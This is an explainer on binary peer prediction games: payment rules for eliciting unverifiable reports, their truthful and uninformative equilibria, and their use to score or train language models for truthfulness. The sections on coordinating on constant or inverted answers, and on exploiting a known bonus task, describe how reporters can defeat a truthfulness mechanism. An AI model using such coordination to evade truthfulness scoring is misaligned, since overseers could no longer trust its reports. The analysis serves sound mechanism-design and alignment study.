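# Truthful and uninformative equilibria when language models play binary peer prediction games

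## What is a binary peer prediction game?

Peer prediction is a method of paying people for information that nobody can check. A buyer, such as a website that collects restaurant ratings, asks several people the same question and pays each person based on how her answer compares with the others'. In a binary peer prediction game, each player observes one of two possible things and gives one of two possible answers. Honest reporting can be a stable outcome, but so can everyone giving the same answer regardless of what they saw.

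Economists and computer scientists developed the theory for human respondents, mainly reviewers and online workers who label data. Researchers now apply it to language models as well, because often no reliable judge is available to mark a model's answers to difficult questions, as Qiu, Carroll and Allen point out in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026).

### Paying for what nobody can check

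In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 methods and calls the general problem "information elicitation without verification". For example, a drug trial depends on participants to report their side effects and whether they drank alcohol. A government takes expert advice on a policy and never learns what the alternative would have done. A police officer has to reconstruct a crime from what witnesses say.

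Asking people for their opinions may work, but *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives two reasons why it often does not. Forming an opinion takes time and effort, and the benefit goes to other people. Raters may also withhold bad ratings because they want to be nice or fear retaliation. A fixed fee gets people to participate but doesn't reward honesty, since they are paid the same whatever they report.

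If the truth comes out later, the buyer can pay for accuracy, as one might pay a weather forecaster. A suitable payment then makes honesty the best policy for a risk-neutral respondent (one who cares only about her average earnings), whatever anybody else does. If the truth never comes out, the buyer can only compare reports with each other. Lehmann stresses that this turns the survey into a game. Each respondent's best report now depends on what she expects the others to report, and they face the same problem.

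### One player's signal as evidence about another's

Miller and colleagues start from the fact that people who judge the same thing make related observations. Two customers of a restaurant have different evenings, but the quality of the kitchen affects both. A bad meal is therefore evidence that the kitchen is bad, and that the next customer is more likely to have a bad meal too. They call one person's observation "stochastically relevant" for another's if different observations by the first person lead to different predictions about what the second will observe. They prove that, barring coincidence, this is true in their setting.

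In their worked example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product leaves a favourable impression with probability 0.85, and a bad one with probability 0.45. A rater should therefore expect the next rater to have a favourable impression with probability 0.71 if their own impression was favourable, and 0.54 if it was unfavourable.

The disappointed rater's estimate of the probability that the next person will be satisfied drops, but it stays above one half. If she were paid only for matching an honest peer, she would do best to report that she was satisfied, so paying for agreement alone can encourage false reports. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation.

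Their remedy is to pay each rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's. The rater reports only what she observed. The centre, which runs the system, knows the relevant probabilities and uses them to convert her report into a forecast of the other rater's report. It then scores the forecast against the other rater's actual report using a proper scoring rule, a payment formula whose expected value is highest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. A rater who lies enters a forecast she thinks is wrong, so if the other rater is honest, honesty is strictly her best reply. She need not calculate anything as long as she trusts the centre to do it properly. *Management Science* published the article in 2005, and later work on peer prediction generally takes it as the starting point.

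In practice, the scheme is hard to use because the centre must know the probabilities. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) describes this as a major impediment and uses a language model to supply the missing predictions. The model there does the scoring and is not a player. A theoretical weakness is more serious for the present subject. The argument for honesty assumes that the other rater is honest, and it does not establish what a rater should do if she expects something else. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that other equilibria may exist and that honesty typically does not have the highest payoff.

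### The candy example

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) uses the following example in an experiment with human players. Some children go trick-or-treating at a house they have picked at random. The house is equally likely to be type A or type B, and the children cannot tell which. Each child secretly receives one candy, either M&M's (MM) or gummy bears (GB). The chance of MM is 0.2 at a type A house and 0.7 at a type B house. A clown, who cannot look in anyone's bag, then asks each child which candy she got and pays her according to her claim and the claims of the others.

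The type of house is the *hidden state*. The candy a child receives is her *private signal*, which has two possible values and which nobody else sees. The *common prior* is the set of probabilities just given (one half for each house, 0.2 and 0.7 for MM). The theory assumes that all the players know these probabilities and know that the others know them. A player's *peer* is the other player whose report affects her payment. Once the house is fixed, the candies are independent draws, so one child's MM does not change the odds for the next child.

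The overall chance of MM is the average over the two houses, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45, so the chance of GB is 0.55. Two children stand at the same door, so the probabilities for the pair have to be calculated separately for each house.

| Two players' signals | House A | House B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both MM | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.265 |
| Both GB | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.365 |
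| Different | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 0.37 |

If the two candies were independent, both would be MM with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The actual probability is 0.265, which is 0.0625 higher only because the candies come from the same house. The probability that both are GB is higher by the same amount (0.365 instead of 0.3025).

A player cares about the probability of her peer's signal given her own. If a child holds MM, the probability that her peer also holds MM is 0.265 / 0.45 = 0.589. If she holds GB, the probability that her peer also holds GB is 0.365 / 0.55 = 0.664. She can get the same numbers by first updating the probability of each house and then using it to calculate the probability of her peer's candy. MM raises the probability of house B from 0.5 to 0.778, and GB raises the probability of house A from 0.5 to 0.727.

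Both conditional probabilities exceed one half, so each child's own candy is also her best guess at her peer's. This was not true of the disappointed rater described by Miller and colleagues, and Kong and colleagues do not require it in their general analysis of the binary game. They assume only that receiving a signal raises the probability that others received the same one, and they point out that a player may still believe she is in the minority. The candy example is therefore a fairly favorable case for honesty, which matters when interpreting players' dishonesty in it.

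### Four ways to play

A strategy specifies what a player reports after each signal she might receive. With two signals and two possible reports, there are four pure (non-random) strategies.

| Strategy | Report after MM | Report after GB |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | MM | GB |
| Inverted | GB | MM |
| Constant MM | MM | MM |
| Constant GB | GB | GB |

Every report under the inverted strategy is false, but anyone who knows that a player is using it can work out her signal from her report. A constant report is true about half the time but carries no information about the signal. In the candy game, inversion would even be slightly detectable if every player did it. GB is the more common candy, so 55 per cent of the reports would be MM instead of 45 per cent.

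An observer can rarely identify a player's strategy from a single report. A child who holds GB and reports GB may be truthful or may always report GB, and these strategies differ only in what she reports when she holds MM. Players can also randomise, so a strategy is described by two numbers, the probability of reporting MM after seeing MM and the probability of reporting MM after seeing GB. Truthful play is (1, 0), inverted play is (0, 1), constant MM is (1, 1) and constant GB is (0, 0). In every other strategy, at least one of the two probabilities is strictly between 0 and 1.

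### Best responses and equilibrium

A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most on average, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. It is called a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium* when players have private information and must infer, from the prior and their own signal, what the others have probably seen.

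A strategy in the candy game is an equilibrium if, when all the other players follow it, a player expects at least as high a payment from the report it prescribes as from the other report. This must hold both when she holds MM and when she holds GB. The equilibrium is *strict* if the prescribed report gives her a higher expected payment in both cases.

In a *truthful equilibrium*, every player reports the signal they received. In an *uninformative equilibrium*, reports do not depend on signals. The simplest example is one where all players give the same report whatever signals they receive. Which of these equilibria exist, and which pay more, depends on the payment rule.

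In an equilibrium, no player wants to change her strategy, but this condition doesn't determine how players would reach an equilibrium or which one they would reach. Miller and colleagues observe that without payments tied to reports, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, including honesty, because no player can do better or worse. The same is true of a flat payment, a fixed sum that no report can change. In this extreme case, the theory can't be used to predict what players will report. If they are honest for a flat sum, the reason must lie outside the payment, such as habit, a taste for honesty, or the effort of thinking up anything else.

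### When the player is a language model

A person in such an experiment sees a candy on a screen, reads the rules and later receives money. A language model is told the prior, the signal, the payment rule and the existence of other players in a text prompt, and its report is a word in its output. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studies a different two-player game with a prompt that describes a matched participant with the same information, lists the earnings for each of the four combinations of choices, and adds "Earnings are in US dollars." A prompt for the candy game could have the same form, with one more sentence to describe the candy.

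Experimenters normally pay no real money. They state a payment in the prompt and vary it by editing the number. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) raises the stakes by multiplying the figures in the prompt by 10, 100 or 1,000, and its condition without incentives differs from the baseline in the wording of the system message (the standing instructions that precede the task). *Artificial Effort* (2026) compares prompts that offer money for each correct answer with prompts that don't, to see whether models react to the offer "despite the absence of actual rewards".

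Equilibrium theory assumes that a player wants the payment. Whether this holds for a language model that reads about a payment is an open empirical question. Stated amounts do seem to affect models' behaviour, but not in the way the theory assumes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that a change of units alone shifted cooperation by as much as 0.636 in Grok, although a player who maximised expected earnings would not react to units. The five models tested moved in different and often opposite directions, and much of the change occurred among stakes too small for a person to notice a meaningful difference. These games tested cooperation rather than reporting, so the result is a reason for caution about stated payments in general, not direct evidence about peer prediction.

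Training maximises a reward by changing the model's parameters, so the model does not need to read a payment rule, understand it or care about money. Qiu and colleagues give each of a model's answers a peer prediction score, which is higher the more the answer helps a separate "expert" model predict what other models answered. For every question, they pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, then train a model on these pairs to make it more likely to give high-scoring answers. This restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through deliberately harmful training.

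Qiu and colleagues hold that their incentive theorem applies both to models trained on the scores and to models that reason their way to a high score while answering. However, success in training does not show that a model not trained on the scores, if told the scoring rule in a prompt, would work out the best report and give it.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an arrangement between the two. Several models judge whether an answer is correct, so each has a binary private signal and makes a binary report. A formula computes payments from the pattern of agreement among the reports. Over repeated rounds, an update rule uses these payments to adjust the probability that each model attaches to "correct" and "incorrect", without retraining the model. The payments therefore change what the system reports next, but the update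 rule, rather than the model, optimizes for them. Unlike in the candy game, the signal is the model's own judgement rather than an observation assigned by an experimenter, so nobody can directly compare the report with the signal to see whether the model was truthful.

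## Why can output agreement pay more for a constant answer than for the truth?

The simplest payment rule for a binary game is *output agreement*. A player earns 1 if her report matches her peer's report on the same task, and 0 otherwise. To apply it, the centre needs only the two reports and no knowledge of the prior. The rule comes from labelling games. In the ESP Game, two players see the same image, type words related to it, and score when both have typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, note that the game has collected labels for over a hundred million images.

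### Payoffs in the candy game

If all the children are truthful, two reports match only when the two candies match, which happens with probability 0.265 + 0.365 = 0.63. If they all say GB whatever they hold, the reports always match and everyone earns 1. The constant answer earns more because the rule pays for agreement, and two candies drawn separately at the same house sometimes differ.

Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium. If her peer is truthful, a child who holds MM earns 0.589 on average by saying MM and 0.411 by saying GB. If she holds GB, she earns 0.664 by saying GB and 0.336 by saying MM. Constant reports are also equilibria, and a player loses more by deviating from them. Lying to a truthful peer lowers her average payment by 0.178 when she holds MM and 0.327 when she holds GB, but if she deviates from a shared constant report, she loses the whole payment.

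Kong and colleagues classify all the equilibria of the binary game when the payment comes from a strictly proper scoring rule. They find between seven and nine equilibria, and in each one all players use the same strategy. Output agreement in the candy game gives players the same incentives as one of these rules, and the game has all nine equilibria.

| Strategy used by everyone | Chance of reporting MM after MM | Chance of reporting MM after GB | Average payment |
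|---|---|---|---|
| Constant MM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant GB | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truthful | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Truthful, with some false GB | 0.849 | 0 | 0.618 |
| Inverted form of the same | 0.151 | 1 | 0.618 |
| Truthful, with some false MM | 1 | 0.247 | 0.586 |
| Inverted form of the same | 0 | 0.753 | 0.586 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin toss is also uninformative, but it pays the least, so a report that ignores the signal is profitable only if the peer can predict it. Inversion pays as much as truth because swapping both players' words does not change whether they match. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves more generally that when the designer does not know the prior, no rule in a large class can make truth pay strictly more than every equilibrium in which players agree to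 swap the labels.

### When truth is an equilibrium

Truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium under output agreement if each signal makes it more likely than not that the peer has the same signal, meaning that Pr(MM | MM) and Pr(GB | GB) both exceed one half. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) calls this condition "self-dominating", and Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, call it strong diagonalization. It is stronger than positive correlation and fails when one signal is common enough, as it does for the disappointed rater in the example by Miller and colleagues.

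Unequal prizes can fix this. If a match on "favourable" pays that rater 1, a match on "unfavourable" has to pay between about 1.2 and 2.4. She would hide a bad experience if it paid less and invent one if it paid more. But the centre has to know the probabilities to find this range, and no single rule works for all of them. *Peer Truth Serum* argues this from the case of two players who saw different signals but, because they started from different priors, now expect the same reports from their peers. A rule that only compares reports offers both players the same expected payments, so the same report is best for both, even though it is false for one of them.

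Constant answers also remain equilibria when the two kinds of agreement earn different prizes. In an example from Jurca and Faltings (2009), *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, a customer rating a plumber earns $2.62 if she and another customer both report bad work, $1.54 if both report good work, and nothing if they disagree. With the example's probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and earns about $1.40 on average. Customers earn $1.54 if they all report good work every time and $2.62 if they all report bad work every time, even though three quarters of them are satisfied. Jurca and Faltings show that under every truthful binary rule with a single peer, some constant answer earns more than honesty. An honest player sometimes fails to match, so her average payment is below the larger prize, which players can collect every time by all giving the answer it rewards.

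### How many constant reporters it takes

Suppose a share *x* of the possible peers always say GB and the rest are truthful. A child holding MM can match on MM only if her peer is truthful and also holds MM, so reporting MM earns her (1 − *x*) × 0.589. Reporting GB earns her the remainder, 1 − (1 − *x*) × 0.589. The truth is better as long as

(1 − *x*) × 0.589 > 0.5, which means *x* < 1 − 0.5 / 0.589 = 0.151.

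Once she believes that more than about 15 per cent of her peers always say GB, she should say GB too. A child who holds GB has no reason to change, since the constant reporters only make her true report safer. If a share *y* always say MM instead, the child holding GB is the one who is tempted, and the same steps give

(1 − *y*) × 0.664 > 0.5, which means *y* < 1 − 0.5 / 0.664 = 0.247.

In general, if a player's peer has the same signal with probability *p*, the tipping point is 1 − 1/(2*p*). It is zero when *p* is one half and reaches only 50 per cent when the two signals always agree. The mixed strategies in the table are at these same tipping points, but the lying is spread across all players rather than confined to some who always lie.

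Careless peers do much less damage to truthful reporting than peers who all give the same answer. A peer who tosses a coin matches either report half the time, so coin-tossers shrink the advantage of truthful reporting but never reverse it. Constant reporters who split evenly between MM and GB have the same effect. Truthful reporting loses its advantage when the deviations favour the same answer, and it is harder to restore than to lose. If everyone starts out reporting GB, a child with MM gains by reporting it only once about 85 per cent of her peers have become truthful.

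*Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) simulates a large population that learns from its earnings. Each player either answers truthfully or always gives one of the two answers, and a strategy spreads in proportion to how much more it earns than the average. The signals are more reliable than the candies. They are correct 80 per cent of the time in one state and 90 per cent in the other, which puts the tipping points at about 31 and 35 per cent. Even so, some populations that start at least half truthful end with everyone giving the same answer. The simulation assumes that players can see how well other strategies pay and can switch, so it applies more to repeated play than to a single round between strangers.

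### Why some uninformative equilibrium always remains

Changing the payments cannot remove the problem entirely. Waggoner and Chen prove this for any rule that compares a finite number of possible reports. If all players ignore their signals, they are playing an ordinary game in which each player picks a report and the rule fixes the payments. By Nash's theorem, every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. The same choices are still an equilibrium when players can use their signals. If the others ignore theirs, a player cannot use her own signal to predict their reports, so she cannot use it to earn more.

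This proof allows for the coin toss, which would be fairly harmless because it pays so little. Jurca and Faltings prove more specifically that any strictly truthful rule has an equilibrium in which every player always gives the same report, though different players may give different ones. For honesty to pay after a positive signal, there must be some number *n* of positive reports among the others at which a positive report pays more than a negative one. If *n* + 1 players always report positive and the rest always report negative, each positive player sees *n* positive reports among the others and has no reason to switch. If a negative player would gain by switching, she switches. Each positive player then sees *n* + 1 positive reports among the others, the same number she saw when she chose to switch, so they all prefer to stay positive. This repeats until nobody wants to switch or everyone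 reports positive, and either result is an equilibrium.

The argument assumes that players agree on their strategies before seeing their signals. If they talk after seeing them, no rule can make honesty strictly best, because a player who already knows what the others will report has the same best report whichever signal she received.

### Rules that use several peers

A designer can still make constant answers unattractive. Jurca and Faltings compare each player's report with three others and pay the main prize only when exactly two of the three match it. A player whose report matches none of the three gets a small payment, and one whose report matches all three gets nothing, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to give the same constant answer. They show that this takes at least four players.

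In the candy game, truth-telling would remain an equilibrium with a prize of 1 for either answer. If the other three children are truthful, a child holding MM expects exactly two of them to say MM with probability 0.364 and exactly two to say GB with probability 0.232. For a child holding GB, the probability is 0.331 that exactly two say GB and 0.190 that exactly two say MM. Honest players would earn 0.346 on average, which is a good deal less than under output agreement but more than a shared constant answer, which now earns zero. Inversion would also remain an equilibrium with equal prizes, so Jurca and Faltings calculate the two prizes from the prior to eliminate it too.

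In the constant equilibrium that Jurca and Faltings's theorem guarantees, three players now always say MM and the fourth always says GB. Each of the three agrees with two others and collects the full prize, while the fourth collects the token sum and would get nothing by joining them. To arrange this, the group must decide who will be the fourth, which Jurca and Faltings consider much harder than giving everyone the same instruction. Alternatively, the designer can pay the token sum for unanimity. The fourth player then prefers to join the others, so it is again an equilibrium for all four to give the same constant answer, but doing so pays them almost nothing.

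These guarantees cover only pure strategies. In simulations by Shnayder and colleagues, the several-peer rule that pays for contradicting a unanimous group still leads populations to a state where nearly everyone gives the same answer. When most players report MM, a report of MM is more likely than GB to agree with exactly two of three peers, so MM spreads. MM stops spreading only when unanimity is so common that the small payment for dissent is worth as much as the rare full prize. By then, everyone's earnings have fallen to about the size of that small payment, but no player can earn more by changing strategy alone.

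Kong and colleagues change what the equilibria pay without changing the equilibria themselves. They fine a player whenever all the *other* players give the same report. Her own report cannot affect the fine, so her incentives do not change, but in a constant equilibrium everyone pays it every time. Combined with a suitable scoring rule, the fine makes truth the best-paid equilibrium. This requires that one signal be more common than the other and that there be enough players for honest reports rarely to be unanimous. In one of their examples, where the chance of the more common signal is between 0.5 and 0.9, 30 players are enough. With only two players, it is impossible to make truth the best-paid equilibrium this way.

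### When the signal is a matter of degree

A child holds either MM or GB, but someone who grades an essay as good or poor forms a finer impression and then has to choose a cutoff. Frongillo and colleagues model this by giving each player a numerical signal, the sum of a quality shared by all the players and a personal error. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0. The designer announces a threshold, and players are supposed to report "high" above it and "low" below it.

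Suppose the threshold is 0.1. A player whose signal is 0.11 should report "low", even though her signal is above the threshold. Half the variation in signals is personal error, so her best estimate of her peer's signal is half her own, about 0.055, and she puts the probability that her peer reports "high" at about 0.48. Truthful reporting still looks like the best choice if the game is analyzed as binary, because players above the threshold expect their peer to be above it with probability 0.64, and players below it expect their peer to be below it with probability 0.69. But the 0.64 is an average that includes players far above the threshold, so it overstates the probability for players just above it.

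If the players just above 0.1 report "low", the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13. Those just above 0.13 now face the same calculation, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone reports "low" whatever they think of the essay. A threshold below zero keeps falling until everyone reports "high". Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and the slightest error starts it drifting. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that in this example their change of model takes output agreement "from useful to entirely useless". They find the same drift with skewed distributions, but distributions with several peaks can have stable informative thresholds. The drift also requires players to keep adjusting to one another over many tasks.

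Waggoner and Chen give an example in which reasoning alone has the same effect. Two players must name the correct answer, X or Y. Three situations are possible, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and X is correct only in the first. The first player always learns which answer is correct. The second player recognises the third situation but cannot tell the first from the second, so if honest she says X in both. When the first player learns that the answer is Y, there is a 58 per cent chance that they are in the second situation, where an honest peer says X, so the first player says X too. The first player now always says X, and the second player's best reply is to do the same. Both then say X even in the third situation, where both know that the answer is Y. Waggoner and Chen do not claim that people reason this way.

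Both results matter for tasks in which a player reports her own judgement, but they don't affect the candy game, where the signals are binary and the best reply to a truthful player is to be truthful. When language models judge whether an answer is correct, as in the peer elicitation games of Chen, Zhu and colleagues, the signal is plausibly a degree of confidence that the model must report as one of two words. If so, a test of output agreement with assigned binary signals would miss this source of instability.

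### Is truth the obvious choice anyway?

An equilibrium is *focal* if players who cannot talk expect each other to choose it because it stands out. Truth has a good claim to be focal. Players are asked for it, and telling it takes no strategic thought. A player who wants to coordinate on a constant answer must guess which one her peers will choose. If she expects the peers who abandon the truth to split evenly between MM and GB, truth remains her best reply no matter how many there are. Waggoner and Chen point out that the ESP Game relies on this kind of reasoning. It matches players at random, so they can use only the image to coordinate.

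The claim weakens when one constant answer stands out. GB is the more common candy, which gives players a reason to pick it, and it also has the lower tipping point. If half of a child's peers have stopped reporting truthfully, she should still report an MM honestly only if fewer than about 59 per cent of that half have chosen GB. Players may also not need to work this out themselves. Jurca and Faltings imagine a public blog that publishes an analysis of the payment rule and the most profitable answer.

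Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium "focal" if it pays every player strictly more than any other equilibrium. Truth is not focal in this sense under output agreement, because it pays 0.63 while either constant answer pays 1. The two senses of the word, salience and higher payoff, lead to different predictions about the same game. A player who looks at the question will probably be truthful, while one who looks at the payoffs and trusts her peers to do the same will look for a constant answer.

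Designers can try to steer players toward truthful reporting. Kong and colleagues observe that a real surveyor would have every reason to encourage participants to report truthfully, instead of just showing them the payments. Waggoner and Chen discuss adding a trusted player who always follows the desired strategy, perhaps in one game out of a thousand. Under output agreement, a trusted player who appears this rarely could work only by changing what players expect of each other. In the candy game, a child whose other peers all say GB would need to meet a truthful peer about 85 per cent of the time before reporting an MM gave her a higher expected payment.

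## What do Dasgupta–Ghosh and correlated-agreement payments change?

Output agreement pays the same for a match whether it comes from what the players saw or from a habit they share, and a centre that looks at a single task cannot tell which. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed asking each player about several tasks. Players who match because of what they saw will match more often on the same task than across different tasks, while players who always say GB will match equally often on both. The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment rewards only the difference between the same-task and cross-task match rates.

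### The rule step by step

In the candy game, a task is a house. The children now visit several houses, and the type of each house is drawn separately. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, set out the rule for two players as follows:

1. The centre gives each player at least two tasks. At least one task is common to both players, and there are at least three tasks in total.
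2. Each player reports on all her tasks.
3. The centre picks a task that both players did, the *bonus task*. Each player earns 1 if their reports on it match.
4. The centre picks one other task for each player, and these two *penalty tasks* must be different. Each player loses 1 if the first player's report on her penalty task matches the second player's report on hers.
5. If there are several bonus tasks, the centre repeats steps 3 and 4 for each and adds up the results.

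Suppose two children both visit houses 1, 2 and 3. The first reports MM, GB, GB and the second reports GB, GB, MM. The centre draws house 2 as the bonus task, house 1 as the first child's penalty task and house 3 as the second child's. Both reported GB for house 2, so each earns 1. But the first child's report for house 1 and the second child's report for house 3 are both MM, so each also loses 1, for a total payment of 0.

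The players must not know which task will be the bonus task, so the centre draws it at random after assigning the tasks. The tasks must also look alike in advance, and each player sees them in her own random order. Shnayder and colleagues prove that a player then gains nothing by varying her strategy between tasks, because her expected payment is the same as if she had used the average of those strategies on every task. Each player can therefore be described by a single strategy for all the houses, as in the one-house game.

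### What each strategy earns

If both children are truthful, their reports match on the bonus task with probability 0.63. Candies from two different houses are independent, so reports on the penalty tasks match with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Each child therefore earns 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 on average. If both invert their reports, each again earns the same as under truth, 0.125. If both always say GB, their reports always match, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

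| Own strategy | Truthful peer | Inverting peer | Constant peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Inverted | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One formula covers these cases and all the random strategies. Let *d* be the probability that a player reports MM after seeing MM, minus the probability that she reports MM after seeing GB. It is 1 for truth, −1 for inversion and 0 for any strategy that ignores the candy, including a coin toss. If *d*′ is the same number for her peer, then each player's expected payment is

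0.125 × *d* × *d*′.

The rule also works for the disappointed rater of Miller and colleagues, who would lie under output agreement. After her bad experience, she thinks an honest peer will report "unfavourable" with probability 0.46 on the same product and 0.35 on another product. Reporting "unfavourable" therefore adds about 0.11 to her expected payment, and reporting "favourable" subtracts the same amount. She is right to think that most people are satisfied, but the penalty cancels the advantage of the popular answer. The centre can apply the rule without knowing any of these probabilities.

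The rewards for honesty are small and uncertain. On a single bonus task, two truthful children each earn 1 about 31 per cent of the time, earn nothing half the time and lose 1 about 19 per cent of the time. Two constant reporters always get zero, which a risk-averse player might prefer. Shnayder and colleagues point out that the centre can reduce this variation without changing the average payment by subtracting the average match over all pairs of penalty tasks instead of the match on one randomly drawn pair. Adding 1 to every payment would rule out losses and leave the incentives unchanged.

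### Constant reports are a weak equilibrium

Suppose all the other children always say GB. If a child also says GB at some house, she matches whether the centre uses that house as the bonus task or as her penalty task. If she says MM, she matches in neither case. The two uses are equally likely and she cannot tell which the centre will choose, so her expected payment is zero whatever she says. Always saying GB is therefore a best response, so everyone doing so is an equilibrium. But telling the truth, saying the opposite and tossing a coin are equally good responses, so the payments give her no reason to prefer always saying GB.

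If a share *x* of the peers always say GB and the rest are truthful, a truthful child earns (1 − *x*) × 0.125 and a constant reporter earns zero. Truth is better for every *x* below 1, so a single truthful peer in a large population is enough to make it the best response. Under output agreement, truth was no longer the best response for a child with MM once about 15 per cent of her peers always said GB. With these strategies, only peers who invert their reports can make truth unprofitable under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, and they have to outnumber the truthful ones.

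The equilibria change as well. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies a version of the rule for a long sequence of tasks and shows that, when each player uses one strategy throughout, there are only three kinds of equilibrium: both players are truthful, both invert their signals, or both ignore them. The four partly truthful equilibria of output agreement disappear, because the best response to a peer who is truthful more often than not is to be fully truthful. But there are now infinitely many uninformative equilibria, because any pair of strategies that ignore the signals is an equilibrium, even if the two strategies differ.

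A weak equilibrium may still be hard to leave. If 90 per cent of a child's peers always say GB, telling the truth earns her only 0.0125 per bonus task, which she may not notice or think worth the trouble. And if looking at the candy takes any effort, the constant answer becomes strictly best when everyone else gives it. Raising the payments doesn't help then, because the expected gain from looking is still zero. It does help when the peers are honest, and Shnayder and colleagues note that a designer who knows the highest possible cost of effort can then scale the payments to cover it.

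### Correlated agreement

Shnayder and colleagues generalise the rule with a matrix that compares how often two signals occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Each entry is the joint probability of a pair of signals on the same task, minus the product of their separate probabilities. For the candies, the matrix is:

| | Peer holds MM | Peer holds GB |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds MM | 0.265 − 0.2025 = +0.0625 | 0.185 − 0.2475 = −0.0625 |
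| Player holds GB | 0.185 − 0.2475 = −0.0625 | 0.365 − 0.3025 = +0.0625 |

Each row and column sums to zero because its joint probabilities and its products have the same total. With two signals, all four entries therefore have the same absolute value, so one number describes the whole matrix.

Correlated agreement follows the same steps as the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule but counts two reports as matching if and only if their entry in the matrix is positive. In the candy game, the positive entries are MM with MM and GB with GB, so the two rules make the same payments. The same is true of every game with two positively correlated signals if the centre knows the signs of the matrix's entries.

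Truthful reporting earns the highest possible expected payment. Each pair of signals adds its matrix entry to the expected payment if the players' reports for that pair count as a match, and adds nothing otherwise. Truthful players match on exactly the pairs with positive entries, so their payment includes every positive entry and no negative ones. In the candy game, this gives 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Players cannot earn more by randomising, because a random strategy earns an average of what the non-random ones earn. If a player always gives the same report, whether she matches depends only on her peer's signal. The payment then includes either all or none of each column of the matrix, and each column adds up to zero, so the expected payment is zero.

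Shnayder and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A rule is *strongly truthful* if both players earn more from truthful reporting than from any other pair of strategies, except that they may earn the same if both relabel the signals in the same way. With two signals, the only such relabelling is inversion. A rule is *informed truthful* if no pair of strategies earns more than truthful reporting, and only pairs in which both players use their signals can earn as much. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule is strongly truthful for two positively correlated signals. Correlated agreement is informed truthful for any number of signals and any correlations between them.

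With more than two signals, the guarantees can differ. Suppose players label photographs and one player's "ape" makes another's "monkey" more likely. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, they would earn more by both saying "monkey" for either animal. Correlated agreement already treats the two labels as a match, so they would earn the same whether or not they merged them. The rule may therefore be only informed truthful here.

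The problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on a large online platform gave each other on 104 questions. The condition that makes the direct extension of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule strongly truthful held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none with more. Neighbouring grades tend to occur together, so students could gain by reporting them as the same grade.

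### When the two rules differ in a binary game

The two rules also differ if the two signals are negatively correlated. Suppose every house has exactly one packet of each candy left, so two children at the same door never get the same one. Honest children then never match on the bonus task but match on the penalty tasks half the time, and the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays them −0.5 on average. Correlated agreement counts different reports as a match and pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Negative correlation cannot occur in the original candy game, where the draws are independent once the house is fixed. It could occur if the players had different abilities, because a judge who is usually wrong will tend to disagree with one who is usually right. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule would then give both judges a negative average payment for honest reports.

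A second difference appears if the centre has to estimate the matrix from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the tasks at random into two halves. The centre estimates the matrix in each half and uses the signs from one half to score the other, so no report affects the signs used to score it. Players can now also influence their payments through the estimated signs. If one child is truthful and the other inverts, their reports are negatively correlated, so the centre pays them for disagreeing and they earn 0.125 each. With the known matrix, they would each lose 0.125.

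They still earn no more than two honest players. Shnayder and colleagues prove that even players free to choose any scoring matrix would earn the most by choosing the true one and reporting honestly. But the guarantee is approximate and requires many tasks. With only a few tasks, the estimated signs may be wrong, and honest players may then be penalized for matching.

### When players know the bonus task

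These guarantees depend on the players not knowing how the centre will use each report. Suppose a child's peer always says GB, and the child knows which house is the bonus task. She says GB there and MM at her penalty house. Their reports match on the bonus task but not on the penalty tasks, so she earns 1 − 0 = 1, eight times what two honest players earn. If both children know the bonus task, they can both earn 1 by saying GB there and giving different answers on the penalty tasks.

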